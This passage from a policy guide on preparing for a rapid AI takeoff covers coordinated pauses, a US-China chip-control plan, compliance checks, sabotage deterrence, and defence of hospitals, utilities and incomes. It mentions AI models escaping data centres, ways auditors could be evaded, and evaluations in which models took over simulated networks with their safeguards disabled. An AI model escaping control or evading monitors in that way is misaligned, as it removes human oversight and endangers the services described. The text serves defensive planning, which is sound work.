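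A conditional promise would make it less risky for a company to go first. Each company could agree not to start any training run above a certain size for 90 days if four named competitors did the same. If one refused, the others would have lost nothing. The companies might first need an exemption from competition law.

### National limits

A government can compel companies that refuse to slow down voluntarily. Chan and colleagues suggest limiting how much AI capabilities may increase within a given period. That would restrict the rapid growth that makes a takeoff dangerous, but it requires a way of measuring progress that companies can't easily dispute, and the estimates for Anthropic already differ widely.

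Chan and colleagues also suggest preparing ways for data centres to pause particular research work, which would be easier to enforce. An operator could then stop one company's AI researchers while a hospital's software in the same building kept running. They also suggest that some automated research should take place only on networks with no outside connection. This would slow research less, but would make it harder for a model to escape or for a thief to copy it.

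A national limit on AI development in the United States looks unlikely for now. President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. But Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development without waiting until 2027.

### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published Plan A, a detailed proposal for an agreement between rival states. The plan is a scenario in which the United States makes only good decisions and other countries behave as they realistically would. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote a small part of the plan, summarises how it would work.

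The United States and China would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because only a few companies can design or make them. The two countries would then use sales records to trace existing chips, and move nearly all of them into licensed data centres that auditors from both sides could inspect. Companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek would keep training and selling models there, but no model could exceed a capability limit, which the two countries would raise together. In the mid-2030s, they would stop raising the limit once AI was about as capable as the most brilliant people, and spend roughly a decade using that AI to work out how to make more powerful AI safe.

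China might agree because it shares many American worries and is behind, so an enforced tie would suit it. The United States might refuse because a tie would end its lead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that American companies must stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China may not want a tie either. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If both countries expect to win, Plan A gives neither what it wants, and it will appeal to them only once both fear the technology more than they fear each other.

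The plan also has to succeed before the agreement breaks down. Astral Codex Ten points out that the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years, and that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. The plan therefore includes a schedule for raising the ceiling instead of an indefinite ban.

Todd, in *What would actually reduce AI risk*, argues for something much smaller. One extra year could greatly reduce the danger if it came when AI was about to start speeding up its own development. Todd thinks an intelligence explosion might otherwise take 3 to 12 months. If it would have taken six, an extra year would triple the time people had to respond, and an agreement would need to last only that year.

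### Checking compliance

Inspectors have to find out how many chips a country has, where they are and what they are being used for. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips.

That may be optimistic for China. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that 7% of China's advanced computing would come from smuggled chips by the end of 2027. Even if China hid no other chips, inspectors would have to find almost four-fifths of the smuggled ones to reach 98.5%. In the same forecast, nearly a third of the computing would come from data centres that Chinese companies rent abroad. Those chips are easier to find, but the host countries would have to take part. New American restrictions may reduce both figures, or make more of the trade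 harder to detect.

The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with 1.5% of a country's chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. That estimate depends heavily on how fast the project could improve its software. If software efficiency kept doubling every 4.5 months, as it does today, then in about 27 months 1.5% of the chips could do as much as all of them do now. A secret project would probably improve more slowly, because it would have few chips for experiments. But it could copy whatever the open projects discovered, so the agreement would have to protect research secrets as well as count chips.

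It is harder to find out what a chip is doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check. One uses security features built into the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. At the time of writing, some of the technology had not been built or thoroughly tested. In the table, the estimate of one to two years comes from Plan A, and the other times are rough judgements.

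| Check | What it can establish | What it can miss | Ready in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales records and satellite images | Where most large groups of chips are | Smuggled chips, and what any chip is doing | Weeks |
| Visits to declared data centres | How many chips there are and how much power they use | Undeclared sites | One to three months |
| Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | Secret projects that staff know about | Projects whose staff are loyal or afraid | One to three months |
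| Audits of computing records | How big the training runs are | Falsified records | Three to six months |
| Monitoring devices at data centres | Whether the work matches what the company declared | Undeclared chips | One to two years |
| Security features in new chips | Whether a chip is obeying the rules | Every chip made earlier | Several years |

Automated AI research would be especially difficult to check. The chips in a large training run exchange so much data that an inspector could often recognise the run from the traffic between machines. But an AI agent that improves a training program uses chips in much the same way as one that repairs a bank's website. To tell the two apart, inspectors would have to read samples of the work, which could reveal a company's secrets to a rival government. It might be simpler to cap all the computing that a company uses for itself and check that the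 rest goes to paying customers. A company could still disguise its own research as a customer's, so auditors would need to know who the largest customers were.

A short agreement doesn't need perfect checks, because a country can't gain much by cheating for a few months with a few hidden chips. Within about three months, the United States and China could declare their largest data centres, promise not to start any training run above an agreed size for 90 days, and admit inspectors at short notice. If the agreement worked, they could renew it while engineers finished the monitoring devices.

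### When to spend a lead

A country that pauses without an agreement has the same problem as a company that pauses alone, and its lead may run out sooner than it expects. Suppose its rival would need four months at the old pace to catch up. At that pace, a three-month pause would cut the lead to one month. But if the rival now moves twice as fast, it will catch up in two months, before the pause is over.

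| Length of pause | Lead left if the rival keeps to the old pace | Lead left if the rival moves twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3 months | 2 months |
| 2 months | 2 months | None |
| 3 months | 1 month | 2 months behind |

A lead therefore allows the longest pause if the country pauses before its rival speeds up. But a country that pauses too early will use up its lead studying models that aren't yet dangerous. The best time is probably when a company has a model that could do most of its research but has not yet put it to work. Its staff would then have the right model to test, and the rival would probably not yet have one that could speed up its own research.

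Waiting longer could increase the lead. If the leader doubled its pace for four months while the rival kept to the old one, the lead would grow from four months to eight. That would be enough for a four-month pause even if the rival then doubled its pace too. However, the leader would have gained those months by running the process it wanted to pause and check. It could also lose the lead overnight if someone stole the weights.

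The leading state won't know exactly how fast its rival is moving, so it should plan for the faster case. It could pause for one month, look at the rival's latest models, and then decide whether it can safely pause for another. It should begin negotiating before the pause, while it still has a lead to bargain with. For example, it could promise to extend the pause for as long as the rival paused too, so neither would gain on the other.

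### Threatening sabotage

States might also restrain one another without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a country close to building AI that would let it dominate others should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals could start by spying and secretly tampering with training runs. If that failed, they could launch cyberattacks on data centres or power stations, and as a last resort bomb them. If every country expects this, none has much reason to try to build such AI. The paper calls this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

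Rivals can use this approach without trusting each other or signing anything, and the United States and China can already do much of it. But the comparison with nuclear weapons is weak in one important respect. A country with well-protected nuclear weapons can still retaliate after an attack, whereas sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, so a government would have to act quickly and on early evidence.

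That evidence would be poor. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's records, could estimate the speed-up only within a wide range, and a foreign spy would usually know less. If only one alarm in five were real, a government that attacked after every alarm would hit a harmless project four times out of five.

If an attack suddenly disabled a country's data centres, the country might not know whom to blame, like the players in RAND's exercises. If its armed forces used those data centres, it might also fear that an invasion was next. Chan and colleagues warn that the prospect of a rival gaining a decisive military lead could itself prompt states to attack first.

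They also recommend that countries state whether and how they would deter a rival from scaling up automated research. Clear limits would prevent some misunderstandings, but they could commit a government to an attack it would rather avoid. Threats would be least dangerous if they were used to enforce an agreement, because both sides would have accepted the limit and inspectors could establish whether either had crossed it. Even then, trade sanctions or an end to chip sales would be a safer first response.

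### The case against slowing

One objection to slowing AI development is that people would die waiting for medical cures that AI could bring sooner. Suppose AI would save a million lives a year and a pause delayed this by one year. Counting only the eight billion or so people alive today, the pause would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.0125 percentage points. If AI would save ten million lives a year and the delay lasted 20 years, the threshold would be 2.5 percentage points. The objection is weak against a short pause but serious against a long one. Astral Codex Ten adds that during a long delay the world would still face dangers that AI might reduce, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

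A pause could also fail to reduce the risk. If companies kept buying chips at the rate of recent years, the first training run after a one-year pause could be about 4.5 times as large as the last one before it, and the companies would have had no models in between to learn from. To avoid such a jump, governments should lift the limit in steps.

Another objection is that careful countries would slow down and careless ones wouldn't. Leading Chinese experts did reject a general slowdown at a forum in Hong Kong, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. They were responding to essays in which Amodei and Altman urged more caution on 30 November. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said scientific evidence and market conditions should set the pace, rather than powerful people with their own interests.

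But the Chinese experts acknowledged the danger. Gong supported safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in aviation. Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, wanted restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University said AI had already begun to improve itself. A rule against unmonitored automated research might therefore be easier to negotiate than a promise to slow down, although it would also slow research.

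Slowing AI could also give governments too much power. Officials inspecting chips would learn a great deal about who was computing what, and large companies could support limits that mainly kept out new competitors. A high threshold would protect ordinary users at first, but it would have to fall as software improved. If a dangerous model needed 100,000 chips today and efficiency doubled every 4.5 months, the same model would need about 16,000 in a year and 2,500 in two. Inspectors would have to visit more and more places, eventually including universities. Astral Codex Ten concedes that stopping this kind of progress entirely could take "authoritarian-seeming interventions". Limits on computing are therefore better suited to delaying dangerous AI by a few years than to preventing it permanently.

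### The US–China dialogue in December 2026

The United States and China have agreed to warn each other about AI accidents, but they have not agreed to limit AI development. They held their first AI dialogue in September as part of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Days later they announced another round and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical, except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where China writes "AI".

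EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant whom VOA interviewed, says each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The United States still has no federal law requiring this. The two countries would then need to agree on what deserves a warning. Triolo suggests warning of any case in which an AI agent gains unauthorised access to computer systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare breach would have met Triolo's standard but probably not the one Chan expects.

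Before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting, Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed that AI should never carry out major military action without human involvement, but VOA notes that no written statement included this. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that China's foreign ministry mentioned keeping AI under human control but no specific limits on military systems. Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 that people must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding is broader, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says neither government has explained how anyone would monitor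 it.

The next round was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. There seems to be no public report on whether it took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Florida.

The wider relationship between the United States and China could help or hurt efforts to agree limits on AI. On 16 November the United States tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, and China's commerce ministry said this violated the two leaders' agreement. But China did not retaliate immediately, and on 24 November it extended a pause in its restrictions on exports of important minerals. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* relays a report that Trump said both leaders wanted AI regulations, which is hard to reconcile with his remarks against global regulation. According to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges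 with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), China prefers to put the United Nations at the centre of any global rules but is willing to keep talking to the United States directly.

### Thirteen days

Treaties normally take far longer than a fast takeoff would allow. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took about three years to negotiate and another 20 months to come into force. The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 is a more hopeful example, because the United States and the Soviet Union settled it in thirteen days.

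During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy made the main decisions with about fifteen advisers. The Soviet Union agreed to remove its nuclear missiles from Cuba. In return, the United States promised not to invade the island and secretly agreed to withdraw its own missiles from Turkey. Cuba refused to admit inspectors, so the two sides settled for having American planes and ships check the missiles on the decks of departing Soviet ships. An AI agreement could likewise begin with the checks that already exist and add monitoring devices later.

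But missiles are much easier to check than AI research. American planes could photograph the launch sites, but a photograph of a data centre doesn't show what it is computing. The Soviet Union would have found it hard to bring the missiles back unnoticed, whereas a company can restart a training run in minutes. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also understood how destructive a nuclear war would be. Today's leaders may not agree that AI is comparably dangerous, especially if nothing has gone badly wrong yet.

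Thirteen days of talks could also be too long. At ten times the old pace, AI companies would make about 130 days of progress in that time, more than the four-month lead in the earlier example. Both sides would therefore need to stop their largest research projects while they negotiated. Kennedy similarly used a naval blockade to stop more weapons from reaching Cuba, but the blockade could have started a war. On the most dangerous day, Soviet forces shot down an American spy plane, and officers on a Soviet submarine considered firing a nuclear torpedo.

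During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive, and their governments set up a direct line only the following year. The United States and China could staff their channel for AI incidents now, agree on the wording of a temporary halt to AI development, and practise using both before the next crisis.

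## Protecting essential services, public health and incomes

Limits on AI development don't affect the models people already have, so utilities, hospitals, banks, employers and welfare agencies have to prepare even if governments agree to slow down. Their problems can overlap. In late November 2026, a cyberattack hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits. Millions of claimants still couldn't use many of its online services on the fifth day, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* calls the attack AI-powered, though the government had not said who was behind it.

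### Which jobs come first

An organisation should start with the defence that has the least time to spare, meaning the time until harm could arrive minus the time the defence takes to build. If a danger could arrive in twelve months and the defence takes ten months to build, work has to start within two months, so it is more urgent than a two-week job against a danger six months away. The timings below are rough judgements and count from the organisation's recognition date.

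| Job | Who does it | When harm could arrive | Time to build the defence | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect systems that don't need the internet | Everyone | Already | Hours to days | First day |
| Practise working without computers and restoring backups | Utilities, hospitals, banks | Already | Two to six weeks | First week |
| Prepare to repeat last month's benefit payments | Welfare agencies, banks | Already | One to two months | First week |
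| Expand disease monitoring and stocks of protective equipment | Health authorities, hospitals | Uncertain, perhaps months | Two to six months | First week |
| Reserve vaccine factories and prepare trials | Health ministries | Uncertain, perhaps months | Six months or more | First month |
| Pass rules for emergency income support | Legislatures, welfare agencies | Probably six months or more | Three to twelve months | First month |

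These jobs mostly need different people, so they can happen at the same time. But IT staff have to do much of the work on the first three, so employers should stop giving them new projects until that work is finished.

### How well AI can attack a network

The clearest evidence on cyberattacks comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tells AI models to attack simulated company networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulation called "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Another, "Cooling Tower", involves industrial equipment. The newest and hardest, "Zero Energy", represents a company doing sensitive research.

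| Results in 2026 | Model | Simulated network | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| July–August | Best model tested so far | The Last Ones | 7 of 10 |
| July–August | Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 |
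| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The May results come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which also tracks the length of tasks that models can complete with 80% success. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI warns that only six of its tasks take people eight hours or more, so it can't measure the newest models precisely.

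Unlike the earlier networks, Zero Energy contains no deliberate route for the attacker. It also has protections such as encrypted internal traffic and a separate computer for administrators. AISI spent five months building it and expected that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but GPT-6.2 Astra did so on the first attempt. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

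The result is less alarming than it sounds, because nobody was defending the network, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' main security features. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* explains that a setup error also gave both models access to internal systems they should have had to break into. The test therefore shows that a model can take over a well-built network from inside, but not that it can get in from outside or avoid a watchful security team. But The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI calling the findings "a floor, not a ceiling", since bigger budgets or better software around the model could improve them.

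Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found in separate tests that GPT-6 Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting weaknesses, but scored 52% at evading detection, against 51% for the older model. It also failed against fully hardened targets. If attackers' ability to break in is improving faster than their ability to hide, paying people to watch for intruders is a good investment. They have to watch at night too, because at the speed of the fastest run, an attack that began at 10 p.m. would be over before 3:30 a.m.

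Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), thinks it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could take over some British organisations' networks on their own.

### How long defenders have

OpenAI's public models have safeguards against hacking, which gives defenders some time. That time runs out when someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model, because users can remove its safeguards and nobody can withdraw it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that the best open models in mid-2026 were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

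Haigh assumes open models lag by four to six months and expects them to match the Astra models during 2027. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, so with that lag an open model could match it between mid-March and mid-May. If the companies that publish their weights also doubled their pace of research, the lag could shrink to two or three months.

The lag could also be longer than Haigh expects, because the latest closed models improved unusually quickly. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, three months after Mythos Preview first completed The Last Ones. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. But Kimi K3 did complete the attack once, and a criminal who can pay for many attempts needs only one success. A hospital or water company should plan to finish its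 urgent work by March.

### Keeping essential services running

**Patching.** The NCSC wants organisations to fix weaknesses within hours. The main risk is that a hurried update crashes the system it should protect. A hospital can reduce that risk by updating one spare machine first, then an office that can tolerate a failure, and finally its wards. If it can't install an urgent update on a system the same day, it should disconnect that system until it can. If the list of exceptions gets longer every week, this step is failing.

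AI can help defenders too. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, recommends using it to strengthen systems and detect threats. AISI has also used frontier models to look for wrong settings on its own research platform. An organisation with few security staff could start by checking its own settings this way, because it can fix many of them without waiting for a supplier.

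**Isolation.** Some systems should have no route to the internet. A water company can separate its offices from the computers that control its pumps, with a link that lets readings out but no commands in. If someone then breaks into the billing system, the pumps are still safe. Engineers will have to drive to a site to change its settings, and a contractor's forgotten remote connection can undo the separation. The Cooling Tower simulation is a reason for utilities to do this soon. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the simulation's ordinary office systems, which happened to protect the industrial equipment behind them. A month later, a newer version of the same model got through them.

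An organisation needs to keep old offline backups and know how long they take to restore. If a hospital has 400 servers and can rebuild 20 a day, full recovery would take 20 days, so doctors and managers should decide beforehand which 20 servers to rebuild first. The prescription system may depend on a login server that nobody put on the list. A practice restoration on spare machines would reveal this in an afternoon.

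**Manual operation.** The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends being able to keep critical services running while isolating damaged systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. For a hospital, this can mean printing a list of patients' medicines and allergies every evening. For a bank, it can mean being ready to let customers withdraw limited cash based on the previous day's balances.

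A utility's main problem is finding enough people. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one post around the clock takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each. A company with 40 remote pumping stations would need about 170 trained operators, and few companies have that many to spare. It should identify the ten most important stations and train 42 people to run them. Recently retired operators could fill some of these posts if the company asks them in advance.

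Employers can also make this problem worse during a takeoff. A company that replaces its control room or payments staff with AI agents will have nobody to take over when it has to disconnect the agents. It should keep enough people to run the essential part of the service until it has got through a practice week without AI.

All four measures would be worth doing even without a takeoff, because they also help against ordinary criminals, floods and software failures. Acting on a false alarm would mostly use up staff time.

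### Why organisations with old systems fall behind

Chan and colleagues suggest that digital attacks and defences could keep pace with each other, which is more plausible for a cloud company than for a hospital. Suppose AI cuts the time needed to write a fix from a week to an hour. A cloud company that can install the fix in four hours is safe after five hours instead of just over seven days. A hospital that needs 30 days to test the fix with its scanners and find a time to switch them off is safe after about 30 days instead of 37. The hospital gains little from the same AI, while an attacker, who doesn't have to test anything on patients, gains as much as the cloud company.

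Some systems never get a fix because the manufacturer has stopped supporting them or has closed. "We all have systems we can't patch," Chichester, an NCSC official, says in Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*. BCS's *Securing the age of AI*, an interview with the British intelligence agency GCHQ, says essential services depend on many industrial control systems designed without security in mind. GCHQ thinks the biggest emerging risk is a divide between organisations that can use AI for defence and those that can't.

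Cheaper attacks also put smaller organisations in danger. In an invented example, an attack on a small clinic has a 5% chance of earning a criminal $10,000, so it is worth $500 on average. A criminal who had to pay an expert $2,000 would leave the clinic alone. But AISI puts the cost of one long attempt at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 with the open model GLM-5.2. At those prices, it would be worth attacking the clinic and thousands like it.

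A small clinic can't hire a security team, and a subscription to a better AI model won't replace its old machines, so it needs outside help. A health ministry could send shared teams to the clinics with the oldest equipment, pay for spare machines on which to test updates, and place a modern, well-protected gateway in front of equipment that can't be replaced. The teams would reach clinics faster if the ministry kept a list of the machines each one has.

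### Biological threats

It is much less clear how soon AI could make a biological attack likely. The most direct evidence is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which gave 153 novices laboratory tasks related to working with viruses. Four of the 77 people who could use AI models and the internet completed the main set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 who could use only the internet, which was not a significant difference.

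That is only mildly reassuring, even about the models and people tested, because so few people in either group succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a large effect. If AI had doubled the success rate, a trial of this size would have had roughly a one-in-four chance of detecting it. People with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, although those differences could be due to chance.

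The trial used models from mid-2025, so it can't show what newer models would do. It also doesn't apply to trained biologists, who might use AI for quite different problems. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 announcement from the British government's DSIT, said AI was already helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they couldn't have done before. It didn't give figures, so the trial is better evidence for the models it covered. Repeating the trial with current models would be more useful than arguing further about the old one. With more participants, and tasks that more of them could finish, a new trial would also be much more likely to detect an effect.

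Health authorities shouldn't wait for the result, because several defences take months to expand and would also help in a natural pandemic.

**Monitoring.** Laboratories can test sewage from more cities and airports for unusual viruses, using existing treatment works and sequencing machines. But an early signal is useful only if someone has the staff and authority to investigate it the same day.

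**Protective equipment.** A hospital with 2,000 staff who each work five shifts a week would use 260,000 disposable masks in six months, at one mask per shift. It could instead buy 2,000 reusable respirators and a stock of filters, which take up far less space and don't depend on weekly deliveries. Staff have to try the respirators on beforehand, because one that doesn't fit gives little protection. Utilities should buy respirators too. If a fifth of the water company's 170 operators fell ill, it could staff only about 32 of its 40 stations.

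Hospitals, care homes and control rooms can install portable air filters within weeks. Unlike vaccines, filters work before anyone has identified the virus.

**Checks on orders and models.** Companies that sell made-to-order DNA can check the order and the customer. A government could make this compulsory fairly quickly, since many suppliers already do it, but the rule would also need to cover suppliers abroad. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data for biological models. AISI reported in October that this worked for openly published protein models, though further training by someone else may undo the protection.

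A government can reserve space in existing vaccine factories, promise to buy the doses, and agree with regulators on how a trial would run, but it can't build and license a new factory in two months. Companies made COVID vaccine doses before the trials had finished because governments had agreed to pay for them even if the vaccine failed. A similar contract would cost some money if the alarm proved false, but the factory could make ordinary vaccines until it was needed for an emergency.

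### Jobs so far

Mass job loss is probably further away than a serious cyberattack. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), an update to an earlier Stanford study, finds what its title says, but it also finds that employment among 22–25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers. AI may not explain the whole gap, since companies also hire fewer young people when they are cutting costs for other reasons.

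Companies are adopting AI fairly slowly. The share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* finds that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion are expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37%.

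In a takeoff, AI could become able to do a job long before anyone loses it. The leading company may keep its best model for its own research, as in the AI 2027 scenario. Even once the model is on sale, employers have to connect it to their records, check its work and decide who is responsible for its mistakes. If AI can do 80% of a nurse's paperwork, the hospital still needs the nurse. Contracts and notice periods also delay job losses.

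Employers can cut jobs without dismissing anyone, so unemployment figures may not show the cuts. If 2% of a company's staff leave each month and it doesn't replace them, its workforce will be 21% smaller after a year. Most of the people affected are those it would have hired. This would look like the gap among young workers that the Stanford economists found, but across many more occupations.

The delay could also end suddenly. If AI use among American firms grew by half a percentage point a month, it would take over four and a half years to reach 50%, but at ten times that rate it would take less than six months. Firms might well move that fast if they could buy an agent that did a whole job without special preparation, and they would all be able to buy it at about the same time. Legislators should therefore write the rules for income support during the delay.

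### What happened in 2020

In spring 2020, the United States sent money to most of its population because of COVID-19, up to $1,200 per adult and $500 per child. The timeline of these payments is a good guide to how fast a government can act when almost everyone agrees there is an emergency.

| Date in 2020 | What happened | Days after the law |
|---|---|---|
| 13 March | President Trump declares a national emergency | – |
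| 27 March | Congress passes the relief law and he signs it | 0 |
| About 11 April | First payments reach bank accounts | 15 |
| 3 June | The tax agency, the IRS, reports 159 million payments worth $267 billion | 68 |
| September | The IRS starts writing to about nine million people who may have missed a payment | About 180 |

Congress passed the law two weeks after the declaration, and the first payments went out two weeks later. The IRS could pay this quickly because it already had bank details for tens of millions of taxpayers. People without recent tax returns, who were often poor, waited longest. The IRS also paid nearly $1.4 billion to about 1.1 million dead people, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending. That was only about half a percent of the total.

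Relying on old tax returns caused a more serious problem. The IRS used returns for 2018 or 2019 to decide who qualified for stimulus payments, so a single person without children who had earned $100,000 in 2019 and lost all their income in March 2020 got nothing that spring. AI could cause the same problem if it replaced well-paid office workers first.

Congress would probably act more slowly in a takeoff than it did in March 2020, when businesses were closing everywhere and the cause was obvious. If firms stopped hiring, legislators could argue for months about whether AI was to blame. They can avoid much of that delay if they pass a law now and specify the conditions under which it takes effect.

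### Choosing how to support incomes

Paying $1,000 a month to five million people, about 3% of American workers, would cost $5 billion a month, or $60 billion a year, before administration. If the government stopped after three months because the alarm was false, it would have spent $15 billion, most of it on people who had lost income anyway. Paying the same amount to all of the roughly 265 million American adults would cost $265 billion a month, about as much as the IRS had paid out in pandemic relief payments by June 2020. A government can therefore afford long-term support for people who have lost their jobs, but probably couldn't pay every adult for long unless AI had already made the economy much larger.

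| Method | Speed | Who receives it | Who misses out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance | Weeks, if the offices can handle the claims | Employees who lose their jobs | People looking for a first job, and many self-employed people |
| Wage subsidies | About a month in Britain in 2020 | Employees whose employer keeps them | Anyone already out of work |
| Cash payments | Two weeks for people with known bank details, months for others | Anyone the law names | People missing from official records |

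Unemployment insurance is the best-targeted aid for people who lose their jobs, and the offices to deliver it already exist. In 2020 Congress added a flat $600 a week to benefits, partly because many states' old computers couldn't calculate a separate increase for each worker. Ganong, Noel and Vavra found in *US Unemployment Insurance Replacement Rates During the Pandemic* (2020) that, as a result, more than two-thirds of eligible workers could receive more in benefits than they had earned at work. States could avoid this by updating their systems in advance.

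A more basic weakness of unemployment insurance is that it normally covers only people who have lost a job. Graduates who can't find a first job can't claim it, although they may be the first to suffer from AI. They would need cash payments, which a government could limit to people under 30 who have left education and earned little in the past three months.

Wage subsidies work well if the jobs will come back. Britain announced on 20 March 2020 that it would pay 80% of the wages of employees with no work to do, and employers could claim from 20 April. A similar scheme would suit a factory closed for six weeks by a cyberattack. If AI has taken over the work permanently, though, the subsidy only delays the loss of the job and discourages people from looking for another.

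Subsidies can also miss the people they are meant to help. The United States gave small businesses loans that they didn't have to repay if they kept their staff. *The $800 Billion Paycheck Protection Program* (Autor et al., 2022) estimates that only 23–34% of the money went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs.

A sensible law would increase unemployment insurance first, add cash for people it doesn't cover, and reserve wage subsidies for temporary closures. It could take effect when new claims from the occupations most exposed to AI had been double their usual level for two months. Because a hiring freeze produces few claims, a sharp fall in young people's employment should trigger the cash payments separately. The higher insurance benefits and the cash payments could end after six months unless legislators renewed them. An ordinary recession might trigger the law by mistake,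 but people who lose their jobs in a recession need the money too.

Welfare agencies should keep an offline copy of last month's payment list and agree with banks on a way to pay it again if the agency's computers go down. The banks would need to confirm the list in person with a named official, because a criminal could send them a false one. If the circumstances of 3% of claimants had changed since then, the other 97% would still get the right amount on time, and the agency could correct the rest later.

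## What households and individuals should do

Public help can take weeks to arrive, as American relief payments did in 2020, so a household should be able to manage without it for that long. Most of what it needs is cheap.

A household should begin with steps that cost little and are easy to undo, because these require much less evidence of a takeoff than drastic steps do. The timings below are rough and count from the household's recognition date. But a household could take the first-week steps today, since they would also help in a storm or against ordinary fraud.

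| Step | When | Cost if there is no takeoff | Can the household undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on a family code word | First week | A few minutes | Yes |
| Secure email and bank accounts | First week | An evening | Yes |
| Copy documents and photographs offline | First week | The price of a storage drive | Yes |
| Store food and water for three days | First week | Little, since the household can eat the food later | Yes |
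| Keep three months' spending in cash | First months | About $480 a year in lost returns on $12,000 | Yes |
| Pay off expensive debt and check insurance | First months | Usually none | Partly, since a lender may not lend again |
| Take a short course while working | First months | Fees and free time | Mostly |
| Leave a job, sell a home or empty a pension | Only on much stronger evidence | Possibly years of income | Rarely |

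### A family code word

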